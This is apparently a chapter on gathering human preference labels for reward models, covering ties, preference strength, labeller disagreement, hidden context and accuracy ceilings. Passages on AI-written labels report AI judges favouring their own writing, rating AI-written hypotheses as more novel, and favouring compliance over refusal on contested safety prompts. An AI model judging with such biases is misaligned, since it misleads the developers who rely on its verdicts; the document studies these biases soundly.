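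### Ties and forced choices

Chatbot Arena lets voters choose "tie" or "both are bad" instead of picking a winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.8 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% of them and "both are bad" 17.0%, so more than a third of the votes had no winner. Anyone building a dataset of chosen and rejected responses must discard these votes or use them in some other way.

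NVIDIA gave its labellers no tie option. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) explains that this was meant to stop labellers from avoiding a choice and make them look for small differences. Labellers could still mark both responses as invalid if both were too bad for a choice to make sense. Three to five people judged each pair, and in 22% of cases their choices conflicted and averaged out to about zero. The researchers dropped these pairs from training. Forcing a choice had turned some ties into disagreements between labellers, although it also showed which way each person leaned. Anthropic also required a choice, but discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference.

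The "both are bad" button records whether answers are acceptable rather than which one is better, and its meaning changed over time. Chen and colleagues found that, for a given pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose even when they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair, which suggests that people were becoming harder to please. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of votes with a winner showed no trend. Collectors can therefore combine choices from different months more safely than they can combine judgments of whether an answer is acceptable.

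### How much better

Many collectors also ask how strong the preference is. NVIDIA's scale has six steps, running from "Response 1 is much better" through "slightly better" in either direction to "Response 2 is much better". The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores the extra information and treats a slight preference exactly like a strong one. Researchers have tried several ways of putting it back:

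- **Margin loss** subtracts a number, such as 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", from the difference in scores, so that a strong preference demands a wider gap.
- **Scaled loss** multiplies the loss by that number, as if the strong preference had appeared three times in the data.
- **Soft labels** treat the strength as a probability, such as 75% for "slightly better" and 95% for "much better".

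In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that people choose these numbers by hand, without a model of how labellers use the scale. They propose an ordinal model that divides the possible margins into one region for each step and learns the boundaries from the data along with the scores. The probability that a label falls at or below a given boundary is σ(boundary − margin).

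On a five-step scale with boundaries at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, if response A scores 1 point above B, the chance of "B much better" is σ(−2 − 1) = 4.7%. The chance of "B much better" or "B slightly better" is σ(−0.5 − 1) = 18.2%, which leaves 13.5% for "B slightly better" alone. The same method gives 19.5% for "about equal", 35.4% for "A slightly better" and 26.9% for "A much better".

The next table shows how strongly each method pushes this pair's scores further apart during training, measured as the decrease in loss per unit of added margin.

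| Method | Label: A slightly better | Label: A much better |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin loss | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Scaled loss | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Soft labels | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Ordinal model | 0.11 | 0.73 |

With soft labels or the ordinal model, a reward gap of 1 nearly minimises the loss for a slight preference, and training would shrink a much larger gap. The margin and scaled losses always decrease as the gap widens.

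The gains so far are modest. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5% on RewardBench, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%. Afsharrad and colleagues' models predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one step about 85% of the time. That test is lenient, because always guessing the middle of a five-step scale would be within one step for three of the five labels.

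Strength labels also vary between labelling firms. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's labellers mostly called one response "better", while labellers at another firm, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". The firms may have taught different habits, or Translated's prompts, which were in other languages, may have been easier and the responses closer in quality. A single set of learned boundaries would not show which explanation is right.

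A collector could instead ask for a separate rating of each response and compare the ratings. NVIDIA's labellers rated each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then chose between them. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the labellers still had an overall preference 45.5% of the time, so ratings miss small differences. Ratings are still useful for training. A reward model trained only to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, slightly more than any of the models trained from scratch on the preferences.

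### Several labels and written reasons

Stiennon and colleagues mostly collected one label per comparison. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA collected three to five, kept the three closest to one another, and averaged them. It dropped about 10% of the pairs because even those three labels were more than two points apart. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which takes account of chance:

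κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, with large disagreements counting for much more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers removed outlying labels and disputed pairs, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose labels averaged zero. Much of this increase is an automatic result of the filtering, because the researchers kept labels that were close together and then measured how close they were. The raw figure is therefore a better guide to how far people agree. The 0.890 reported for HelpSteer3-Preference was also measured after similar filtering and needs the same caution.

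Extra labels can also show how much people disagree. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts for which at least ten people judged the same set of responses, so researchers can tell a 6 to 4 split from a unanimous choice.

Labellers explained their choice in 44% of the Community Alignment data, and NVIDIA asked for a sentence or two of explanation for every choice in HelpSteer2-Preference. Explanations help people audit the labels, but it is less clear that they improve a model. Wang and colleagues trained a generative judge on the HelpSteer2-Preference explanations to write a justification before its verdict. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a version trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%.

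### Feedback from ordinary use

Chatbot users sometimes react to answers without being asked. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such reactions in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

The team had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort the messages into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. A relevant follow-up question counted as mildly positive. After discarding the neutral messages, they had 186,000 rated responses. Each user saw only one answer, so there were no comparisons to train on, and the team trained an ordinal model to predict the level directly.

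The larger of the two reward models matched people's choices 62.5% of the time on a benchmark of human preferences, close to the 64.6% of the best conventional model tested. For the same amount of data, feedback from more users produced a better model. The method is attractive because conversations are abundant and nobody has to pay for labels.

However, users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels. Without this correction, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs where refusing was right, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on pairs where answering was right. A few hundred labels therefore largely determined how the model balanced refusing and answering. The feedback also consists of judgments of single answers, the kind that grew harsher over time on Chatbot Arena.

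### Labels written by AI models

A language model can also replace the labeller. GPT-4 supplied the judgments for UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used datasets from 2023. Using a model avoids the expense of recruiting, training and monitoring people. Lambert puts the cost of a typical contract for human data at about $500,000 and says much of the early work is thrown away.

On everyday chat, a model judge can come close to human raters. In Chiang and colleagues' check, GPT-4 agreed with Arena voters 75.6% of the time and with the experts 76.3% to 81.0% of the time. But it judged the same lopsided pairs as the human raters, so chance accounts for much of this agreement too.

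AI judges did much worse on scientific hypotheses. When Bao and colleagues asked them which of two hypotheses was more novel, the judges' answers matched the scientist's ratings only 53% to 61% of the time. A reward model trained on the scientists' own ratings reached 69% in biology and 64% in social science. Two of the judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also rated hypotheses written by AI as more novel than the authors' own. Newer models may do better, but testing this would require more human ratings.

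The same is true of any dataset with AI-written labels. A reward model that scores well on it has learned to match the AI judge, including faults such as GPT-4's known bias toward its own writing. The labels don't show whether people would have made the same choices or how much they would have disagreed. Asking the judge repeatedly doesn't measure that disagreement either, because every answer is a sample from the same model.

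For some tasks, a collector can label comparisons without asking a person or a judge. Lambert gives the example of prompting a model to describe the ocean with and without an instruction to use only lowercase letters, then marking the lowercase answer as chosen. A program can check this label, but the label shows only that the answer followed the instruction, so a reader might still prefer the other description.

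## Finding out why labellers disagree

When several people judge the same comparison, their labels show how much they disagree but not why. The remedy depends on the cause. A second check can catch a careless click, but it won't help if one person likes short answers and another likes long ones.

The agreement rate is partly luck. If people choose each side about half the time, two labellers who guess will agree on 50% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, the statistic from the NVIDIA studies, corrects for this. For the 73% agreement between labellers and researchers in the 2020 summarisation study, it comes to

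κ = 1 − 0.27 / 0.50 = 0.46.

Kappa also depends on what the labels record. In the Chatbot Arena check, kappa between the voters and the expert is again about 0.46 if the labels record whether the left or right answer won and the sides were random. If the labels record which model won, kappa is slightly below zero, because the voters and the expert both heavily favoured GPT-4-Turbo.

Neither number reveals the cause of the disagreement. Two labellers would agree about 73% of the time in each of these invented cases:

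- **Slips:** everyone has the same opinion of every pair, but each label has a 16% chance of being a mistake.
- **Close pairs:** one response is plainly better in 46% of pairs, and the others are so close that people choose at random.
- **Different tastes:** every pair offers a concise and a detailed answer, 84% of people always choose the concise one, and 16% always choose the detailed one.

More labels would distinguish these cases. If the same people judged the same pairs again, they would often change their choices if the cause was slips or close pairs, but never if it was different tastes. If 100 people judged each pair and the cause was close pairs, they would split about evenly on the close pairs and agree unanimously on the rest. Slips and different tastes would both give splits of about 84 to 16, but with different tastes the same 16 people would be in the minority every time.

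Unclear tasks are a fourth cause. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another reassuring. Each would probably stick to that reading when asked again, so the disagreement looks like a difference in taste until clearer instructions reduce it.

| Cause | Same person asked again | Many people asked | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | sometimes changes | lopsided vote, with different dissenters each time | more labels per pair |
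| Near-equal quality | often changes | close to an even split | a tie option |
| Unclear task or instructions | mostly repeats the choice | split by how people read the task | clearer prompts or rules |
| Lasting taste or values | mostly repeats the choice | split by person, similar across pairs | a record of who chose what |

### Asking the same person twice

Few datasets include repeat judgments by the same person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use memories of them, had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. People who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat their choices at this rate, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Choices marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested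 their models only on the "much better" ones.

The sample is small, and some of the changes may have been to the middle option, "about the same". Still, 68% is no higher than the rate at which two different people agreed in several of the studies described earlier, so people can disagree often without having different tastes.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for labellers in the PRISM dataset who had scored the same reply more than once. One labeller saw the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They found 44 cases in which a labeller's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% of these to the labeller having no real preference and 32% to the labeller making up a preference on the spot, as when one labeller scored a neutral answer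 about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54.

That division depends partly on how the researchers defined the categories. They classed an unstable score as "no preference" if the content was trivial and as a made-up preference if it was contentious, so the percentages mostly reflect what the 44 replies were about.

The team also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. It includes three pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing in different words. When the same person rated both requests in a pair, the ratings were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

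Inconsistent labellers also tended to be lenient. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that these errors don't cancel out when labels are averaged. But some of the effect may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything above 90 can't be very inconsistent.

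Asking everyone twice is expensive, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used reward models to look for wrong labels. They trained ten on Anthropic's comparisons, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the margins by which the models scored the chosen response above the rejected one. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average was negative, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the label.

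The team then had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. Its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. In a typical pair near zero, someone wants a running routine, and one reply asks what kind of running while the other asks what kind of program. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the training pairs with the lowest margins did worse than chance, and reversing those labels improved the models.

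Sincere minority choices would produce the same pattern as slips, so this is weaker evidence of slips than it looks. All ten models learned from the same pool of labels, so they all reflect the majority's preferences. Reversing a minority's labels would raise accuracy on a validation set that mostly reflects the majority, just as correcting slips would.

### When the votes split evenly

A few of the comparisons from the 2020 summarisation study received many votes. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used these votes in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to study how agreement affects training. Labellers split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries. Both ask whether a road trip should revisit childhood places or go somewhere new, and one also asks for the best route. On another pair, labellers voted 22 to 0. Both summaries are about dating a married man who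 still lives with his wife, but the losing one is garbled.

Mistakes alone would rarely produce an even split. If each of 22 labels had a 16% chance of being a mistake, a pair would split 11 to 11 about once in 5,500 times. Gooding and Mansoor chose these pairs as illustrations, but the pairs fit their argument that agreement depends heavily on the gap in quality between the summaries. An 11 to 11 vote could also come from two groups with firm, opposite tastes, and only repeat judgments by the same people would show whether it did.

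Gooding and Mansoor then built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One had the highest agreement, one the lowest, one a range of agreement similar to the full dataset's, and one was chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on a range of agreement learned fastest and was the most accurate. The model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

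They also checked the scores against expert ratings of machine-written news summaries. The table shows the rank correlation for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 means the same order as the experts and 0 means no relation.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
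| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that training on easy pairs can teach a reward model superficial signs of quality, and that collectors should include harder pairs. Their evidence is fairly weak. They report that the random set and the range set had similar levels of agreement, yet the correlations for factual consistency are 0.69 and 0.35. If two sets with similar agreement can differ that much, the differences between the range set and the high-agreement set may also be due to chance.

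The poor result for low-agreement pairs is easier to trust because it holds for every quality in the table and is unsurprising. When labellers split 11 to 11 on a pair, a single label doesn't show which summary people prefer.

### What people disagree about in chat

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined disagreements over chat answers in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four of its 189 labellers, who could call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including the disputed ones that NVIDIA left out of the public release. Its labellers rated each response separately, so the researchers inferred each person's preference from the difference between their two helpfulness ratings.

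One study called a pair of responses diverging if labellers preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement between labellers after correcting for chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. Several causes can apply to the same pair, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

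| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
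| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response describes the server in the first person, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt. Labellers also disagreed over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Safety-related causes of disagreement appear only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

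The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, and that underspecified tasks and response style account for more than 75% of the disagreements. The exact shares are uncertain because the samples were small. Three of the researchers also independently classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other.

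A larger problem with the conclusion is that the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from reading the pairs, without asking the labellers. They could see that two answers differed in length, but not whether the person who chose the short one usually likes short answers. Someone who found the two answers about equally good and picked one on a whim would have produced the same label. The study shows that sensible people could disagree about most of these pairs, which is strong evidence against treating all dissent as error, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement would remain if the same people judged the pairs again.

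### How models score disputed pairs

If half of labellers prefer each response, a reward model should give the two about the same score. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley–Terry models based on Llama-3-8B, some on the majority choice for each pair and others on every individual label. They then checked whether the difference between the two scores was smaller on disputed pairs than on agreed ones.

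AUROC here is the chance that a random disputed pair has a smaller margin than a random agreed pair. It would be 0.5 if margins were unrelated to disagreement. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489. On MultiPref, two much larger reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.494 and 0.400. All these scores are below 0.5, so the margins were, if anything, slightly larger when people disagreed.

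Training on every label did not fix this, although in theory it should push the margin for an evenly split pair towards zero. The paper doesn't establish why. It may be because the two responses in a disputed pair often differ in an obvious feature, such as length, that the model has learned from other pairs to weight heavily.

A generative judge was no better. The researchers allowed it to declare a tie and counted how often it named a winner.

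| Labellers' verdict | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

When labellers disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Such a judge penalises models that developers have deliberately made cautious.

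To see how this affects a benchmark, the researchers searched WildBench, which uses a language model to score responses to user requests, for prompts likely to divide people. Among the 50 most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's judge favoured compliance in all 21. They recommend that general benchmarks use only pairs on which people agree. This makes the labels easier to defend but removes many of the requests where a chatbot's answer is most debatable.

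### One score for two groups

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model. This may be the labeller's identity, income or mood, or the instructions that applied that day.

Suppose that 60% of labellers choose concise answers over detailed ones 90% of the time, and the other 40% choose the detailed answer 90% of the time. In the pooled labels, the concise answer wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons.

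| Labellers | Choose the concise answer | Bradley–Terry margin |
|---|---|---|
| Concise group | 90% | +2.20 |
| Detailed group | 10% | −2.20 |
| Pooled | 58% | +0.32 |

The fitted margin of 0.32 implies a mild preference that no labeller has, since it greatly understates the first group's preference and reverses the second's. The model would match 58% of the labels, whereas one given each labeller's group could match 90%. The totals would be the same if every labeller had a 58% chance of choosing the concise answer, so we can't detect the groups from the pooled labels.

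With more than two responses, the fitted score can even contradict the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count. This is the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. Say that three labellers out of five rank three responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. The results are:

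- A beats B 60% of the time
- A beats C 60% of the time
- B beats C 100% of the time

A's average is 60%, and B's is (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%, so the reward model scores B above A. Most people prefer A to B, so the model's accuracy on comparisons between the two is 40%. Without C in the data, it would put A first, so the order of A and B depends on what else the collector included.

Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. In the paper's main example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from users who are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grant makes the answer 1 point worse for each of the 80% who are well off and 10 points better for each of the others. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant.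 If the benefit were only 2 points, the average would be −0.4 and it should not. The labels are identical in both cases, with 80% against mentioning it. This is why, as the paper proves, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

Some kinds of disagreement don't cause this problem. If the random variation in people's judgments is the same for every response, then under mild conditions the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their average value. Variation from ordinary slips may be close to uniform, but differences in taste often affect some responses much more than others.

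### Differences between countries and groups

Labellers' backgrounds are one kind of hidden context that collectors can record. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for communities in seven countries. Their method improved performance on minority preferences by up to 7 points over the baseline, so background helps to predict at least some of what people will choose.

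But people from the same country also differ widely. In the five-country survey behind the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues scored participants on whether they chose traditional or secular answers, and whether they favoured security or self-expression. Every country had many people in each of the four combinations, and an average near the middle.

Some of that spread is probably due to chance. Each person saw 20 prompts, and 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each person saw about seven per dimension. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who chose at random among the traditional, balanced and secular answers would typically score about 0.15 from the middle.

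Other research has found little difference between groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments, with ten people judging which of two actions was preferable in each everyday scenario. All the recorded demographic groups chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. Individuals may still have disagreed, since people within each group can differ even when the group averages match. In such cases, a reward model would gain little from knowing a labeller's age or sex.

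### Ranges of scores, personal scores and written rules

One response to hidden context is to predict a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response an average score μ and a spread σ, which is large when people's opinions vary. The chance that someone prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ, like the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. With a gap of 1 between the averages, A wins 92% of the time if both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% of the time if both are 2.

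They tested this on Anthropic's data, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness without telling the model which is which. They estimated that the text itself could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels alone, 77% for the harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture shows that the method detected that information was missing.

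The spread can also make a model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that scored each response by the low end of its range did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

In the *Diverging Preferences* tests, a version of this method predicted choices poorly, with 53.3% accuracy on MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues improved it by also training on ties and on the strength of each preference. Accuracy rose to 66.4%, about the same as the 66.3% of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but the AUROC for spotting disputed pairs was higher, at 0.615 compared with 0.458. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this second improvement, because it depends only on which response has the higher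 average score.

These models need several labels per pair, or some other sign of how labellers differ. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the share of labellers who chose each response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) first removes logically inconsistent labels as errors, but keeps differences of degree, such as when one labeller calls the rejected response "normal" and another calls it "bad".

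Another option is to learn a separate score for each person or group. This requires many choices from the same people, and the median labeller made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment but only 19 in PRISM. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) criticises relying on binary comparisons when preferences differ in unrecorded ways, and argues for ternary ones. Personal scores also assume that people have stable preferences. If someone reverses a third of their choices within three days, a personal model may mostly reflect their mood when they made them.

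Developers can instead write clearer rules. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how much room rules leave for personal judgment, which they call annotator discretion. Suppose a user says they feel tired and can't concentrate. A labeller who puts accuracy first may choose a reply that lists possible illnesses, while one who wants to reduce anxiety may choose a reply that recommends rest.

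The researchers had GPT-4o judge which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. The pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness data and a safety dataset from Peking University. In 15% to 20% of pairs, some principles favoured one response and others favoured the other. In the rest, either no principle favoured a response or all those that did favoured the same one.

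When the principles agreed, labellers chose the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in the Peking data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The labellers had never seen the 21 principles, a single principle was enough to count as agreement if no other opposed it, and GPT-4o decided what each principle implied. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the same data, it went against GPT-4o's reading 9.3% and 6.9% of the time, respectively, so some of the labellers' dissent may be disagreement with GPT-4o.

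The study argues more convincingly that labellers always need some discretion. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs that no rule covers but creates more conflicts, while making principles narrower reduces the conflicts but leaves more pairs uncovered. Courts manage this discretion with written reasons, precedents and appeals, which preference labels normally lack.

### When labellers share a mistake

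Labellers can agree closely and still be wrong. If every labeller chose the longer answer without reading it, kappa would be 1 and the labels would measure only length. The labellers who favoured copied sentences in the 2019 summarisation study may have shared a similar habit. Labellers may also share a taste for agreeable answers, which a later section discusses.

A shared preference can also hide differences between labellers. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people from several cultures chose between morals for stories. Among morals written by people, they favoured those from their own culture. But in every condition tested, they preferred morals written by language models, even though these varied less across languages than the human-written ones. A data collector who offered only model-written morals could record high agreement and miss the cultural preferences.

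Removing disputed labels makes this harder to notice. In its review of earlier work, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that majority voting can under-represent some social groups and warns that even methods meant to respect diversity may select one acceptable answer and discard the others.

Repeating the question doesn't show why labellers disagree either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a labeller who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test while measuring the wrong thing. They suggest interviewing labellers about how they understand the criteria, and testing statistically whether different groups use the same criterion in different ways.

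## Working out the highest accuracy the labels allow

The label ceiling is the highest pairwise accuracy any predictor could reach on a given set of labels. If four in five people prefer the first of two responses, a reward model that scores it higher will match a randomly chosen labeller 80% of the time. No model can do better on that pair, because the prompt and responses don't show whether the labeller is in the minority. Statisticians usually state this limit as an error rate, the Bayes error, which *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) defines as the best achievable error rate for a given data distribution.

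If a share p of labellers prefers the first response in a comparison, the accuracy ceiling for that comparison is the larger of p and 1 − p. The ceiling for a whole test set is the average of these larger shares. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses the same formula for labels with more than two options.

### From agreement rate to ceiling

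Most comparisons have only one label, so collectors seldom know p. They often do know the agreement rate. Two labellers agree if both choose the first response or both choose the second, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

When p is 80%, this comes to 68%. That is below the 80% ceiling because a labeller sometimes takes the minority side, unlike the best predictor, which always takes the majority side.

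Let m be the larger share and a the agreement rate on one pair. Since 1 − m is never more than m,

a = m² + (1 − m)² ≤ m² + m(1 − m) = m.

The ceiling m is therefore never below the agreement rate a, and the two are equal only when everyone agrees or people split evenly. Rearranging the formula for a gives 2a − 1 = (2m − 1)², so m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

A test set contains many pairs, and usually only their average agreement rate, A, is known. That is enough to give a range:

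A ≤ label ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

The ceiling is at the lower end of its range if people are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair. It is at the upper end if the majority is the same size on every pair, because the average of the square roots of unequal numbers is less than the square root of their average.

When the agreement rate is 73%, the highest possible accuracy is between 73% and about 84%, depending on why people disagree. In the invented cases from the previous section, it is 0.46 × 100% + 0.54 × 50% = 73% if 46% of pairs were clear and people chose at random on the rest, and 84% if every label had a 16% chance of being a slip. For the 66.9% agreement on news summaries in the 2020 study, the range is 66.9% to about 79%.

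These bounds treat every label as an independent draw from the same group of people. Labellers who confer will agree more often, so their agreement rate would overstate the ceiling for labels that people gave alone. The calculation also assumes that the agreement rate comes from the same kind of pairs as the test set, that there are no ties, and that each test pair has one label.

Finally, the predictor must not be given information about who gave the label. In the earlier example of concise and detailed answers, giving it the labeller's group raised the ceiling from 58% to 90%.

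### Scoring above the agreement rate

Researchers have often treated the agreement rate as the ceiling on model accuracy. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this claim in journal papers, university lectures and online posts. An earlier review had already listed 20 systems that beat the agreement rate.

They tested the claim with two simulated labellers who sorted items into two classes. Each item had a number x, and each labeller put the item in the first class with probability σ(x). They trained a simple model on 1,000 of these labels, then compared its choices with the labellers' on 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.16 between the two labellers and about 0.35 between the model and a labeller.

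The classes were equally common, so these kappas correspond to agreement rates of about 58% and 67.5%. The formula above puts the ceiling between 58% and 70%, so the model's result is consistent with the formula even though it exceeds the labellers' agreement rate. The model exceeded that rate because it always chose the likelier class, while the labellers sometimes chose the other one. It also did so in many settings where the labellers had different standards, but it could fall below the rate when they relied on information it lacked.

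The next table applies the bounds to results from Stiennon and colleagues. It also compares their 6.7B reward model with the majority vote of at least three labellers. The last column gives a threshold for claims of superhuman judgement.

| Summaries | Labellers agree | Ceiling at most | Model matches one labeller | Model matches group vote | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B supervised | 68.6% | 80.5% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 82.8% |
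| Reddit, 6.7B supervised | 70.8% | 82.2% | 69.7% | 77.8% | 84.1% |
| Reddit, 6.7B human feedback | 60.4% | 72.8% | 62.3% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| News, 6.7B supervised | 66.9% | 79.1% | 66.5% | 80.0% | 81.8% |

In two rows, the model matches a labeller slightly more often than another labeller does. This makes it a good predictor of what people choose, much as an opinion poll predicts a stranger's vote better than a neighbour's vote does, but it doesn't make the model a better judge of summaries than the labellers.

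A claim of superhuman judgement needs a right answer that exists apart from the labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) assumes that such an answer exists, although nobody can observe it. If one labeller being right never makes another less likely to be right, two labellers are both right at least as often as the square of their average accuracy. Labellers who are both right also agree, so the agreement rate, A, is at least that high, and the average labeller's accuracy is at most √A. A model would then beat the average labeller if it matched the group vote more often than √A, which is the threshold in the table.

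The reward model doesn't pass in any row. The standard errors on its agreement with the group vote run from about 4 to 10 points, so it might pass a larger test on some of these summaries. Failing also doesn't show that the model is worse than a person, because the method can only confirm success.

Even a pass would depend on a second assumption, that when the group vote is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. A reward model learns from labellers' choices, so it may well repeat mistakes they share, such as favouring a summary for its length. When people disagree because of taste, there may be no right answer.

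### A perfect model on three pairs

The ceiling is easy to calculate when the true margins are known. Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and a test set contains equal numbers of pairs with margins of 0.2, 1 and 3. A perfect reward model gives every pair its true margin.

| True margin | Perfect model's accuracy | Two labellers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 60.7% |
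| 3 | 95.3% | 91.0% |
| Average | 74.4% | 67.4% |

The perfect model is right about 74% of the time. The 67.4% agreement rate alone would place the ceiling between 67.4% and 79.5%.

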